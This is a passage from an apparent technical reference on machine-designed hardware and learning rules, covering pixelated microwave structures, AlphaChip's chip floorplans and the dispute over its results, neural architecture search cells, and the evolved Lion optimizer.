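For an earlier amplifier, Karahan, Liu and Sengupta used a search to design only the output matching network. The finished chip worked from 30 to 94 GHz, with a maximum output between 16.7 and 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) and an efficiency between 16% and 24.7%. Chenna's amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency, but efficiency also depends on frequency and manufacturing process, so these figures don't show which method is better.

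Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, compared simulation and measurement more directly. They used a similar method to design a circuit-board filter meant to pass low frequencies and block high ones, with a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, each 0.9 millimetres wide. Measurements agreed closely with the simulation. Up to 7 GHz the filter lost less than 0.36 dB, so at least 92% of the power got through, and beyond 9.5 GHz less than 1% did.

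Claims that these designs outperform human ones come largely from the people who made the designs. Sengupta told The Engineer that the structures create "previously unachievable performance" when connected with circuits. Sengupta also said that the method can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones, so human designers still have to correct them.

### "Humans cannot really understand them"

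The physics of these structures is known, and a simulation can calculate the fields and currents everywhere in a pattern. Engineers can also use the simulation to predict behaviour in untested conditions, such as another frequency or a slightly wider strip of metal. Sengupta's remark that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Thompson and Layzell could not make such calculations or predictions for the part of their circuit that measured time.

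Engineers can point to the inductor in a template design, but they cannot divide a pixelated pattern into parts with separate functions. A single patch of metal may store energy, carry current and affect its neighbours at the same time, in proportions that change with frequency. Simulation gives the combined result but does not separate these roles, and nobody can estimate that result by looking at the pattern.

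Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet that he cannot explain why his student's designs are better than his own. This is a somewhat different problem from explaining what each part does. Even a complete account of the parts might not explain why the design is better, if the search simply tried far more shapes than a person could.

### When the requirements change

Engineers can often modify a design without knowing what its parts do, by changing the objective and searching again.

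Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms to design bent-wire antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites, and built the best antenna from each algorithm. Both looked odd, but they outperformed the contractor's hand-designed antenna in tests. A change of launch vehicle then put the satellites into a much lower orbit, which changed the antenna's requirements. Within a month, Lohn, Linden and colleagues had a new design with a single wire in place of the earlier four symmetrical arms, described in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (2005). According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the algorithms needed only minimal changes, mostly to their objectives. The satellites launched on March 22, 2006.

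NASA could accept these antennas without knowing what each bend was for, because engineers can measure most of what an antenna must do, such as how strongly it radiates in each direction. It also helped that people could state the new requirements precisely, since a new search is of little use to someone who doesn't know which requirement the old design fails to meet.

Using a structure outside its intended band is riskier. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues trained their network to predict scattering at 19 frequencies from 1 to 10 GHz. If a pattern let a signal through at 20 GHz, neither the network's predictions nor the objective would reflect it. A full simulation could reveal the problem, but only if someone ran it at that frequency.

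When a circuit is built from a template, an engineer often knows which part to examine to explain its behavior. For example, an engineer can work out from length alone that an open-ended side branch a quarter of a wavelength long at 10 GHz blocks signals at 10 GHz, passes them at 20 GHz and blocks them again at 30 GHz.

Repairing a finished chip that misses its specification is even harder. A new search can produce a different pattern, but designers still won't know what went wrong with the old one, and the next pattern may have the same fault. Trying small changes blindly is slow. An 18 by 18 grid has 324 pixels, which make 52,326 pairs, and testing every pair at three minutes per simulation would take more than three months. A trained network could test them much faster, but it would miss any fault that its training simulations had left out.

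### Finding the parts afterwards

Two studies from 2026 tried to find working parts in patterns that a search had already produced.

Zhou, Bannister and colleagues looked for them by measuring the electric field just above their filter. Their probe contains a crystal that changes the polarization of light depending on the field's strength. Because the probe is mostly glass, it hardly disturbs the device, whereas some of Thompson and Layzell's probes stopped their circuit from working.

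At the frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous metal path from input to output, much as in an ordinary transmission line. A gap one pixel wide separated this path from the unconnected pixels around it. Zhou and colleagues think these pixels may slow the wave by coupling to the path across the gap, but they didn't remove the pixels to test this. At 8.2 GHz, where the filter begins to block the signal, standing waves appeared, and at 10 GHz the energy stayed near the input. The researchers compare this behaviour to that of a conventional coupled-line filter, but say it corresponds only "somewhat".

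In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave the problem to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had no calculator or simulator. (This is Jonathan Zhou, not Han Zhou, who led the filter study.) The model received each layout as a grid of text characters, along with reference data on a few simple shapes. It had to describe the layout as an *equivalent circuit*, a network of familiar components that behaves like the metal. Engineers can check the description by calculating the circuit's behaviour and comparing it with a full simulation of the layout.

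The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated pixel. For example, it described one matching network as a ladder of components that lowers the impedance in steps, followed by an inductor to ground.

The model's numerical estimates were less reliable. Zhou and Sengupta measured the distance between the predicted and simulated reflection on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 2. For the eight matching networks that a genetic algorithm had designed, the average error was 0.30, while guessing 50 ohms every time would have given 0.76. The model tended to predict features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it estimated the intended operating frequency to within 15% for only three of the eight networks.

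In all eight designs, the model's equivalent circuit was mainly a chain of components, the arrangement textbooks teach for matching networks, so these patterns may be more conventional than they look. But the model also produced equivalent circuits for five random patterns that nobody had designed or optimized, with a lower average error of 0.15. An equivalent circuit can therefore be a useful description of a pattern without explaining why the search chose it.

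Repair is a more practical test of whether such a description helps. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications. The model could change up to 12 of the 324 pixels in each design and request five simulations. It improved all seven, and five met their specifications. Its first edits, made before it saw any simulation of its changes, had already improved all seven, but only two designs met their specifications at that point.

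One repair changed just two pixels. The model identified a large piece of metal as a plate connected only to ground, and proposed disconnecting it from ground and joining it to the signal path, where it would add capacitance. The model predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 dB to 0.42 dB. In simulation, the loss fell to 0.456 dB, so the structure wasted about 10% of the power instead of 17%.

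A repair took a median of 19 minutes of the model's time, plus a few minutes for each simulation, and cost about $3.60, far less than the experiments on Thompson's chip. However, Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the model with an ordinary search that was allowed the same number of simulations and changes, so some of the success may have come from trial and error. They also checked the repairs only in simulation and studied only single-layer patterns. Nobody has shown that the method would work on Chenna's designs, where metal in up to seven layers can interact.

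### Keeping the parts from the start

Engineers can also restrict the search so that the design keeps recognizable parts. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* replaces free pixels with adjustable conductors, partly because arbitrary pixel changes can break connections or violate manufacturing rules, particularly in structures with several layers. Some settings control the outline of the structure and which metal layer each section uses, and others adjust the width and position of short segments. The result should also be easier to follow, since an engineer can still trace each winding, although many small adjustments could make it hard to tell why a particular segment has its shape.

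*K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Sengupta's group on designing amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive".

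## Google's machine-made chip floorplans

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and since 2020 a neural network has chosen part of their layout. The network places only the large components. Engineers have already decided what each component does and what it connects to, so this search has far less freedom than one that shapes a wireless structure pixel by pixel. Even so, some of the layouts looked so odd that Google's chip engineers took years to trust them, and researchers still disagree about whether the network's layouts are better than those from other methods.

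### Floorplans, macros and netlists

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A TPU has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block starts as a *netlist*, which lists its components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny logic gates that number in the millions. A block also has up to a few hundred *macros*, much larger components that are mainly memories. *Floorplanning* means deciding where all of these go.

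The positions matter because long wires slow signals and use more power, and because only so many wires fit through any one area. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers normally work. They place the macros themselves, then have commercial software place the standard cells and evaluate the result, which takes up to 72 hours. Then they adjust the layout and try again, often for months.

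### Placing one macro at a time

Mirhoseini and Goldie's group at Google trained a neural network to place the macros, a method that Google later named AlphaChip. It works as follows:

1. The network receives the netlist and the details of the next macro, starting with the largest.
2. A program divides the block into a grid and rules out any square where the macro would not fit or would make the area too full. The network assigns a probability to each remaining square, and the program picks one accordingly.
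3. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler method positions the standard cells in a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.
4. The program scores the complete layout, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. The reward is zero until the last macro is in place, and then it is:

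reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion is an estimate of how crowded the wiring will be in the worst tenth of the grid squares, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01. All three terms are penalties, so the best layout is the one whose reward is closest to zero.

The reward is a proxy that takes milliseconds to compute. The quantities engineers care about come from the commercial software, which is too slow for training. The network needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and even 10,000 evaluations at 72 hours each would take about 82 years if run one after another.

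The network can also apply what it learns on one block to others. In the main experiment, the researchers pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block.

### Half-perimeter wirelength

The wirelength term is an estimate too, because the layout has no wires yet. For each *net*, a set of pins that must be connected, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins, then adds its width and height. This is half of the rectangle's perimeter. Measured in grid squares, the formula is:

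half-perimeter wirelength = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

Suppose a net has pins at (2,3), (7,5) and (4,9). The x values run from 2 to 7 and the y values from 3 to 9, so the estimated wire length is (7 − 2 + 1) + (9 − 3 + 1) = 6 + 7 = 13.

Many versions of the formula leave out the extra 1s and would give 11 here. That is also the shortest possible total wire length for these pins if wires run only horizontally and vertically. Three wires of lengths 4, 3 and 4, meeting at (4,5), achieve it. The extra 1s add the same amount to every layout, so they don't affect which layout scores best.

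The estimate is less accurate for nets with more pins. Four pins at the corners of a 10 by 10 square have a half-perimeter of 20 without the extra 1s, but connecting them takes at least 30 units of wire. Mirhoseini and colleagues partly correct for this by scaling up the estimate for larger nets. The estimate still ignores detours around crowded areas, and it treats wires the same whether their signals arrive with time to spare or too late.

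In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Anna Goldie recalled that Google's chip engineers were "kind of angry" when the researchers first showed them half-perimeter results. The engineers wanted to see the length of the routed wires, congestion, timing, power and area. One of them then developed the fast congestion estimate that became part of the reward.

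### Results on five TPU blocks

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their method with the TPU team's own layouts and with RePlAce, a placement program from academic researchers. For each method they kept the macro positions and had commercial software place the standard cells and estimate the wiring. The results for the second of five blocks show how mixed the picture was (lower is better throughout):

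| Block 2 | RePlAce | Human designers | Google's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst negative slack (ps) | 97 | 75 | 59 |
| Total negative slack (ns) | 6.6 | 98.1 | 170 |
| Area (µm²) | 785,655 | 830,470 | 694,757 |
| Power (W) | 3.52 | 3.56 | 3.13 |
| Wirelength (m) | 61.07 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| Horizontal congestion (%) | 1.58 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Vertical congestion (%) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Negative slack is the amount by which a signal arrives too late, and total negative slack is the sum for all late signals. The layout from Google's method used 16% less area and 12% less power than the human layout, and its latest signal was less late, but its total negative slack was 73% higher. If none of its signals was more than 59 picoseconds late and the total was 170 nanoseconds, at least 2,800 signals must have been late. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 1,300 for the human layout.

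RePlAce had by far the best total slack for this block. Mirhoseini and colleagues still counted its layout as unusable, because later design steps can repair moderate timing problems but not horizontal congestion above 1%.

The network's layouts had a smaller worst slack than the human ones on all five blocks. They had a larger total slack on three blocks, used more power on two and had longer wires on two. These figures support the claim that the layouts were comparable to human ones, but not the claim that they were better in every respect. The TPU team supplied the figures for its own layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the commercial software.

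### Layouts that looked strange

Mirhoseini and colleagues published blurred pictures of two layouts of the same block, one by a person and one by the network. The network arranged the macros in a ring around the standard cells. Its layout had 55.42 metres of wire, and the human one had 57.07 metres.

Goldie told Sequoia Capital that people tend to line macros up neatly and put the logic in the middle, whereas the network also produced curved arrangements. Curves can shorten the wires, but human designers found them too complex or too risky to attempt. The wires are probably shorter partly because a ring of macros avoids the corners, which straight rows along the edges fill. If wires run only horizontally and vertically, the corner of a square is twice as far from the centre as the middle of a side is.

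The researchers noticed other patterns in the network's layouts that make sense to an engineer. The network tends to put macros close together if data passes between them, which helps with timing. It also leaves enough room for the standard cells, even on a block it has never seen. The researchers hypothesize that the first pattern arises because the network represents each component partly by averaging over its neighbours in the netlist, so connected macros get similar representations and end up in similar places.

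These floorplans are fairly legible. An engineer can name every macro, see which ones are far apart and trace the wires between them. It is harder to explain why the network produced one arrangement rather than any of thousands of similar ones, but human designers would struggle to explain their own layouts in that way too.

### Who takes responsibility

At Google, an engineer or a small team owns each TPU block and gets the blame if anything goes wrong with it. Goldie said the owners had to choose a strange-looking layout over their own and take responsibility for it, and that this choice might also make them look bad at their jobs. The researchers showed the TPU team new data every week for about two years. Goldie said the network's layouts had to be better "in every single metric" before an owner would pick one. None of the five published layouts meets that standard if it is taken literally.

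*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a comparison Google ran on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts from the network, human experts and two commercial programs, using only the final measurements and without knowing which was which. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. The network came first most often, followed by the human experts. The network beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest.

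That is a sensible way to decide, since neither pride nor appearance affects the choice. But nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison, because the blocks are confidential and the software licences forbid publishing the competitors' results.

Google then sent more of the network's layouts for manufacture in each of three TPU generations, with 10 in August 2020, 15 in September 2021 and 25 in October 2022. Azalia Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that the first working chip was a big milestone, because it would have been very costly if the AI had missed something.

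The owners' caution seems reasonable, even though software could measure every layout. They had to choose a layout before the final wiring existed, and an outside company did much of the remaining work. If a problem appeared late, the owners would have to repair a layout they hadn't designed, without knowing which of its odd features mattered.

### Checking a layout that nobody drew

Before a factory makes a chip, engineers run a series of checks on the finished layout, known as sign-off. Three of them matter most here:

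- A design-rule check looks for shapes that the factory cannot make reliably, such as two wires that are too close together. ("Design rule" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this reference.)
- A comparison of layout and netlist works out from the finished shapes which components are connected, then checks that these are the connections the netlist calls for.
- Timing analysis adds up the delays of the gates and wires along each path and checks that every signal arrives before the next tick of the clock.

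None of these checks depends on who placed the macros or why. They are trusted checkers in the sense introduced earlier, although the checking programs are large. They work because the chip follows ordinary digital conventions. Timing analysis, for example, needs a clock, so it could not have checked Thompson's tone detector.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a replication study from the University of California, San Diego, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) ran layouts from people, AlphaChip and several other programs through the same commercial software, up to the final wiring. Every layout passed the design-rule check except those for one design in one manufacturing technology. There, the check found violations in every method's layout, including the human one, because the researchers had set up the test design with a few badly positioned connection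 points. The violations had nothing to do with the placement.

These checks cannot detect an error in the netlist itself. They also cannot show whether a better layout exists, which is the subject of the dispute over AlphaChip.

### The dispute over baselines and data

The best-known critique is *The False Dawn* (2023) by Igor Markov, who has worked on chip layout for more than 20 years. He doubts that Google's method improved on existing ones, mainly for the following reasons.

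One objection is that the network was compared with weak alternatives. Mirhoseini and colleagues had tested it against RePlAce, human designers and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts harmful changes less often as it runs. Annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the network's. But Google's version of annealing could only swap macros, flip them or shift them to a neighbouring square. In an unpublished study, a second group at Google added two more kinds of move, and annealing then produced better layouts than the network in less time.

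Goldie and colleagues reply that a Google committee reviewed that study and found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say that Markov co-wrote it and did not disclose this when he cited it as independent evidence.

Markov also objects that Google withheld important information. It has not released the TPU blocks, so nobody else can reproduce the published results. The 2021 paper did not mention that the researchers had used starting positions from commercial software when grouping standard cells into clusters. The advertised six hours did not include the 48 hours of pre-training.

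The missing starting positions mattered less than critics thought. The San Diego group first found that starting positions improved some results by up to 10%. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with newer code and a different technology, the results were about the same without them. Google also found no loss in quality in its own test.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper that the performance claims had "been called into question", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The next day it withdrew a favourable commentary by Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego researchers. A year later, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues regard this as vindication. Markov still said that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed, according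 to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

### Testing AlphaChip again

Google's network did badly in the San Diego researchers' first comparison, published in 2023. Goldie and colleagues objected that the San Diego team had not run the method properly. The team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. It had also used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and half as many graphics processors. Some training runs had stopped too early, and the test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, which is much older than a TPU's.

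The researchers redid the work in response to these serious objections. In the new version, which a journal accepted in December 2025, they started from a pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024. They used 256 processes, doubled the length of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On a public test design from Google, their runs scored better than Google's published reference run, so they had probably set the method up correctly.

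The main comparison covered three designs in three technologies, or nine cases:

- A commercial placement program had the shortest routed wires in eight of the nine cases.
- Simulated annealing had shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip had the better total slack in more than half.
- Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases that involved the two larger designs, and took less than 12 hours for each design.

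AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one of the larger designs, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial program.

Google was right that pre-training matters. When Cheng and colleagues made a 532-macro version of Google's test design, the network learned nothing useful from scratch but succeeded with pre-training. Annealing still got a slightly better proxy score on that design, and its layout needed an estimated 3.42 metres of wire, compared with 3.89 for AlphaChip's.

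This is strong evidence against a general claim that AlphaChip outperforms people and older methods. It is weaker evidence about Google's own chips, because the network was trained on TPU blocks and may do better on similar ones. The San Diego group also left out a newer program that Google now recommends for placing standard cells, in order to test the method as published in 2021. AlphaChip could therefore be useful to the TPU team and still perform worse than ordinary commercial software elsewhere.

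### A better score and a worse layout

The new study also contains a clear example of how a proxy can mislead. These are the results for its largest design in 7-nanometre technology, in order of proxy cost:

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (m) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.063 | 27.2 | 629 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | 941 |
| Commercial program | 1.541 | 23.3 | 225 |
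| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | 820 |
| Human experts | 1.614 | 24.6 | 193 |

AlphaChip had the best proxy cost and the longest wires. The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing.

In this study, the proxy cost is the wirelength estimate plus half the congestion and half the density. AlphaChip and the human experts had almost the same wirelength estimate, at 0.072 and 0.073. AlphaChip scored better because its layout was less dense and had less estimated congestion, but the commercial software routed the human layout about as cleanly. The search had been avoiding a problem that a later step could handle. Better timing would not have improved its score, because the proxy cost doesn't measure timing.

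Cheng and colleagues also tested the proxy on 30 good layouts of a smaller design. Proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final routed wirelength but only 0.09 with final total slack, where 1 means both put the layouts in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For two of these layouts picked at random, the one with the better proxy cost would have the better total slack about 55% of the time.

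Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this test for leaving out layouts with high proxy costs. They also argued that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since language models are trained to predict the next word. Including bad layouts would probably raise the correlation, but a search spends its final stages choosing between good layouts, and this proxy predicts their timing poorly. A weak proxy can still lead to a good result, but the only way to find out is to measure the final layout and compare it with strong alternatives.

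### The position in 2026

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the 2021 results by anyone outside Google. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published Markov's article, has attached an expression of concern to it while investigating whether he made the necessary disclosures. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist who has long doubted Google's claims, told Communications of the ACM that the company could settle the dispute over its results by running AlphaChip on public test designs.

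Proxy cost remained in use after the argument about it. naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* describes a 2026 contest that ranked macro placements by their average proxy cost on a set of public designs. The winning entry scored 0.9507 with no overlapping macros. Such a contest takes few resources to run and is easy to judge, but it does not show which entry would make the best chip.

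AI systems have also begun to change the circuits themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimized circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. Verification is harder for these changes because redesigning a circuit can alter its logic, which moving a macro cannot do. Engineers therefore also have to establish that the new circuit computes the right thing.

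*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested AI agents on taking circuits from a written specification to a physical layout. Independent software tested whether each design worked, then checked its layout and, for digital circuits, its timing and power. Over 396 runs with six agents, only 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones passed. The agents often failed to account for how one design stage affects another, lost working versions while trying to improve them, or could not repair faults the checks had found.

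## Neural network architectures and learning rules found by search

A neural network's *architecture* is its arrangement of calculations, including which layers it has and how they connect. Its *weights* are the numbers used in those calculations, often millions or billions of them. Engineers traditionally choose the architecture and the *learning rule*, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used automated search to find architectures and learning rules.

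A network's architecture is much easier to understand than its weights, but it shows only what the network could calculate. A network trained to find tumours in X-rays and another trained to recognise dog breeds can have the same architecture, and their different weights determine which task each performs.

### Searching for a cell

In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published an early version of *neural architecture search*, in which one neural network generates architectures for others. They trained each generated network and used its accuracy as a reward for the network that had generated it. In 2018, they and two colleagues published NASNet, which narrowed the search to a small module called a *cell*. The full network is a stack of many copies of the cell.

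Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, describe a cell as a small graph. Its input nodes hold the results of the preceding cells, its intermediate nodes process data from earlier nodes, and its output node collects their outputs. Each connection applies an operation from a short list, such as a 3×3 convolution, which slides a small filter across an image.

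Suppose a cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes, each of which draws on two earlier nodes. The first intermediate node has one possible pair of sources, and the others have three, six and ten, so there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 possible wirings. If each of the eight connections can use any of seven operations, there are 7⁸ ways to assign the operations, which makes just over a billion possible cells.

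Fully training a billion networks is infeasible, so searches use cheaper approximations. The search that produced the AmoebaNet cell trained each candidate for only a few passes through the data. DARTS, from 2019, blends all the possible operations on each connection, adjusts the blend while it trains the weights, and then keeps the strongest operations. Both searches optimize performance after little training as a proxy for performance after full training.

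### Why the found cells are wide and shallow

Shu and colleagues compared the wiring of five well-known cells from different searches: NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS and SNAS. They defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from input to output, and its width as the number of intermediate nodes that take their data directly from the inputs. A node that takes half its data from the inputs counts as half. The five cells were generally close to the widest and shallowest their search spaces allowed. For example, the DARTS cell has a width of 3.5 and a depth of 3, while the limits for a cell with four intermediate nodes are a maximum width of 4 and a minimum depth of 2.

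To find out why, the researchers kept each cell's operations and rewired its connections at random. Deeper and narrower versions trained more slowly, and at a high learning rate one version of the DARTS cell didn't learn at all. When they kept the wiring and chose the operations at random instead, training speed hardly changed, although a person reading the diagram might well have looked at the operations first.

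A simplified cell with one input x and only linear operations shows part of the reason. In the widest version, node i computes Wᵢx, where Wᵢ is its matrix of weights. In the narrowest, each node reads only the one before it, so node i computes WᵢWᵢ₋₁…W₁x. Training goes more smoothly if the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move, changes gradually as they move. Shu and colleagues proved that their bound on how fast the gradient can change is larger for node i of the narrow cell by this factor:

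λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λᵢ₋₁

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of each earlier matrix, roughly the most the matrix can stretch its input. If each of three earlier matrices can double its input, the bound for the fourth node is eight times as large.

Fast training does not guarantee a more accurate network. Shu and colleagues rewired all five cells into the widest and shallowest form and trained them fully. Errors fell for all five on the CIFAR-100 image set, but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny ImageNet. All the differences were less than one percentage point.

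The common pattern arose mainly because the searches measured candidates' performance before training had finished, which favoured cells that train quickly.

### Comparisons with random networks

For every cell in that comparison except AmoebaNet, some of the randomly rewired versions were more accurate than the original. Saining Xie and colleagues had similarly shown in 2019 that randomly wired networks could compete with expert designs. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar had found that random search, which tries candidates picked at random, did about as well as other search methods or better. Christian Sciuto and colleagues got a similar result, and traced part of the problem to searches that make all candidates share one set of weights to save time. A candidate's score then depends partly on weights tuned for other candidates.

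Much of the quality of architectures found by search probably came from the people who designed the search space. They usually based it on architectures that experts already knew worked, so even a random architecture from it was fairly good.

There may be no particular reason why node 2 feeds node 4 in a cell found by architecture search, because the search could have returned any of thousands of cells that score about the same. It makes sense to compare a found architecture with random ones from the same search space before spending months on its details. If it performs no better than they do, its details probably don't need a special explanation.

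Even a good explanation of a cell would not explain the network's weights. The networks in Shu and colleagues' final comparison each had three to five million weights, and knowing that a cell is wide and shallow doesn't help explain what those weights do.

### An evolved optimizer

Random search does much worse in some other search spaces. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues looked for a better *optimizer*, the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. They tried more than two million random programs, and the best was far worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer for most large networks. An evolutionary search in the same space found a program that beat AdamW, so that program is less likely to be an arbitrary pick from many equally good programs.

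AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set how far the weight moves.

Each candidate in the search was a program, written as a list of assignments built from about 45 mathematical functions. Chen and colleagues chose this format partly because people can analyse a program more easily than a neural network. The search started from copies of AdamW. It repeatedly picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or changed one statement in the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program.

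The search scored each program by using it to train a tiny model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. Programs sometimes kept improving on the tiny models while getting worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger before choosing one.

### From 21 statements to a short rule

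The table below lists the chosen program, with shorter names and rounded constants. In it, w is a weight, g is its gradient and lr is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The variables m and v carry over from step to step, and interp(x, y, a) means (1 − a)x + ay. The program outputs the update and the new values of m and v.

| | Statement | Role in the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `g = clip(g, lr)` | None, people deleted it after tests |
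| 2 | `m = clip(m, lr)` | None, line 7 overwrites m |
| 3 | `a = sqrt(0.627)` | None |
| 4 | `b = sign(v)` | None |
| 5 | `b = v - v` | None |
| 6 | `g = arcsin(g)` | None, people deleted it after tests |
| 7 | `m = interp(g, v, 0.9)` | Blends the gradient with the memory |
| 8 | `c = m * m` | Part of taking the sign of m |
| 9 | `v = interp(g, m, 1.109)` | Updates the memory |
| 10 | `a = tanh(a)` | None |
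| 11 | `lr = lr * 0.000217` | Sets the step size |
| 12 | `update = m * lr` | Applies the step size |
| 13 | `c = sqrt(c)` | Part of taking the sign of m |
| 14 | `update = update / c` | Part of taking the sign of m |
| 15 | `wd = lr * 0.46` | Part of weight decay |
| 16 | `c = square(c)` | None |
| 17 | `wd = wd * w` | Part of weight decay |
| 18 | `m = cosh(update)` | None, the next step overwrites m |
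| 19 | `lr = tan(1.457)` | None |
| 20 | `update = update + wd` | Adds weight decay |
| 21 | `lr = cos(a)` | None |

Eight of these statements (2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 16, 19 and 21) cannot affect the outputs. Software removed them by tracing which statements each output depends on. By the end of a typical search, such statements made up about 70% of a program. They can still help the search, because each mutation alters only one statement, and a larger change may need several mutations that have no effect until the last one is in place. Neutral mutations seem to have helped Thompson's circuit in the same way.

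People had to finish the simplification. The software kept line 18 because m is one of the outputs, but a person can see that the next step overwrites m before using it. Lines 1 and 6 change the result, so Chen and colleagues tested removing them and saw no loss of quality. Lines 8, 13 and 14 divide m by the square root of m², which leaves only its sign.

The last simplification was less exact. Lines 7 and 9 together are equivalent to a single blend of the gradient into the memory. Chen and colleagues gave that blend a constant of about 0.99, which is 0.9 × 1.1. The program's own constants give 0.9 × 1.109, or about 0.998, which would make the memory last roughly five times as long. The final rule therefore closely resembles the evolved program but is not equivalent to it, and the evidence that it works comes from tests of the final rule itself.

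They called the rule Lion. In each step it does the following:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

new w = w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

The learning rate is η, and λ sets the strength of *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its memory is −0.02 and its gradient is 0.3, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. Then c = −0.018 + 0.03 = 0.012, so its sign is 1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0001 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.49985, and the new memory is −0.0198 + 0.003 = −0.0168. A gradient of 30 would have moved the weight by the same amount. With a gradient of 0.1, c would have been negative and the weight would have risen to 0.50005.

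### How well people understand Lion

Several of Lion's properties follow from the formula. It stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so Chen and colleagues could train one image model on 8 chips instead of 16. Its steps are usually larger than AdamW's at the same learning rate, so it needs a smaller learning rate.

The formula also shows a weakness. Apart from weight decay, Lion's step doesn't shrink as a weight approaches its best value, so at a fixed learning rate the weight can keep jumping back and forth across it. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, notes that the sign function can cause convergence problems in some models and describes a refined version of Lion that uses the arctangent, which changes smoothly near zero.

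It is less clear why Lion often produces more accurate networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which steers training towards solutions that work better on new data. In one test on ImageNet images, a network trained with Lion fitted its training data less closely than one trained with AdamW but classified more new images correctly (77.4% compared with 75.5%). Its performance on the training data also fell less when the researchers added random noise to its weights. These results are consistent with the explanation but do not rule out others.

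Lion's developers could at least test the parts of its rule separately. When they used the same blend of current and past gradients for both the step and the memory, Lion did worse than AdamW and four other hand-designed optimizers. In other tests, Lion had little advantage on some older image networks and on very large text collections. It is probably no better than AdamW when each step uses fewer than 64 training examples.

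The conditions used to score candidates can also visibly affect the resulting optimizer. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolved rule that combines the sign of the gradient with terms like AdamW's. Its moving averages span unusually few steps, perhaps because the search scored each candidate on a training run of only 500 steps.

Lion is probably the easiest to understand of the artifacts covered so far, but understanding its formula does not explain what a particular network trained with it has learned.

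### A learning rule that is itself a neural network

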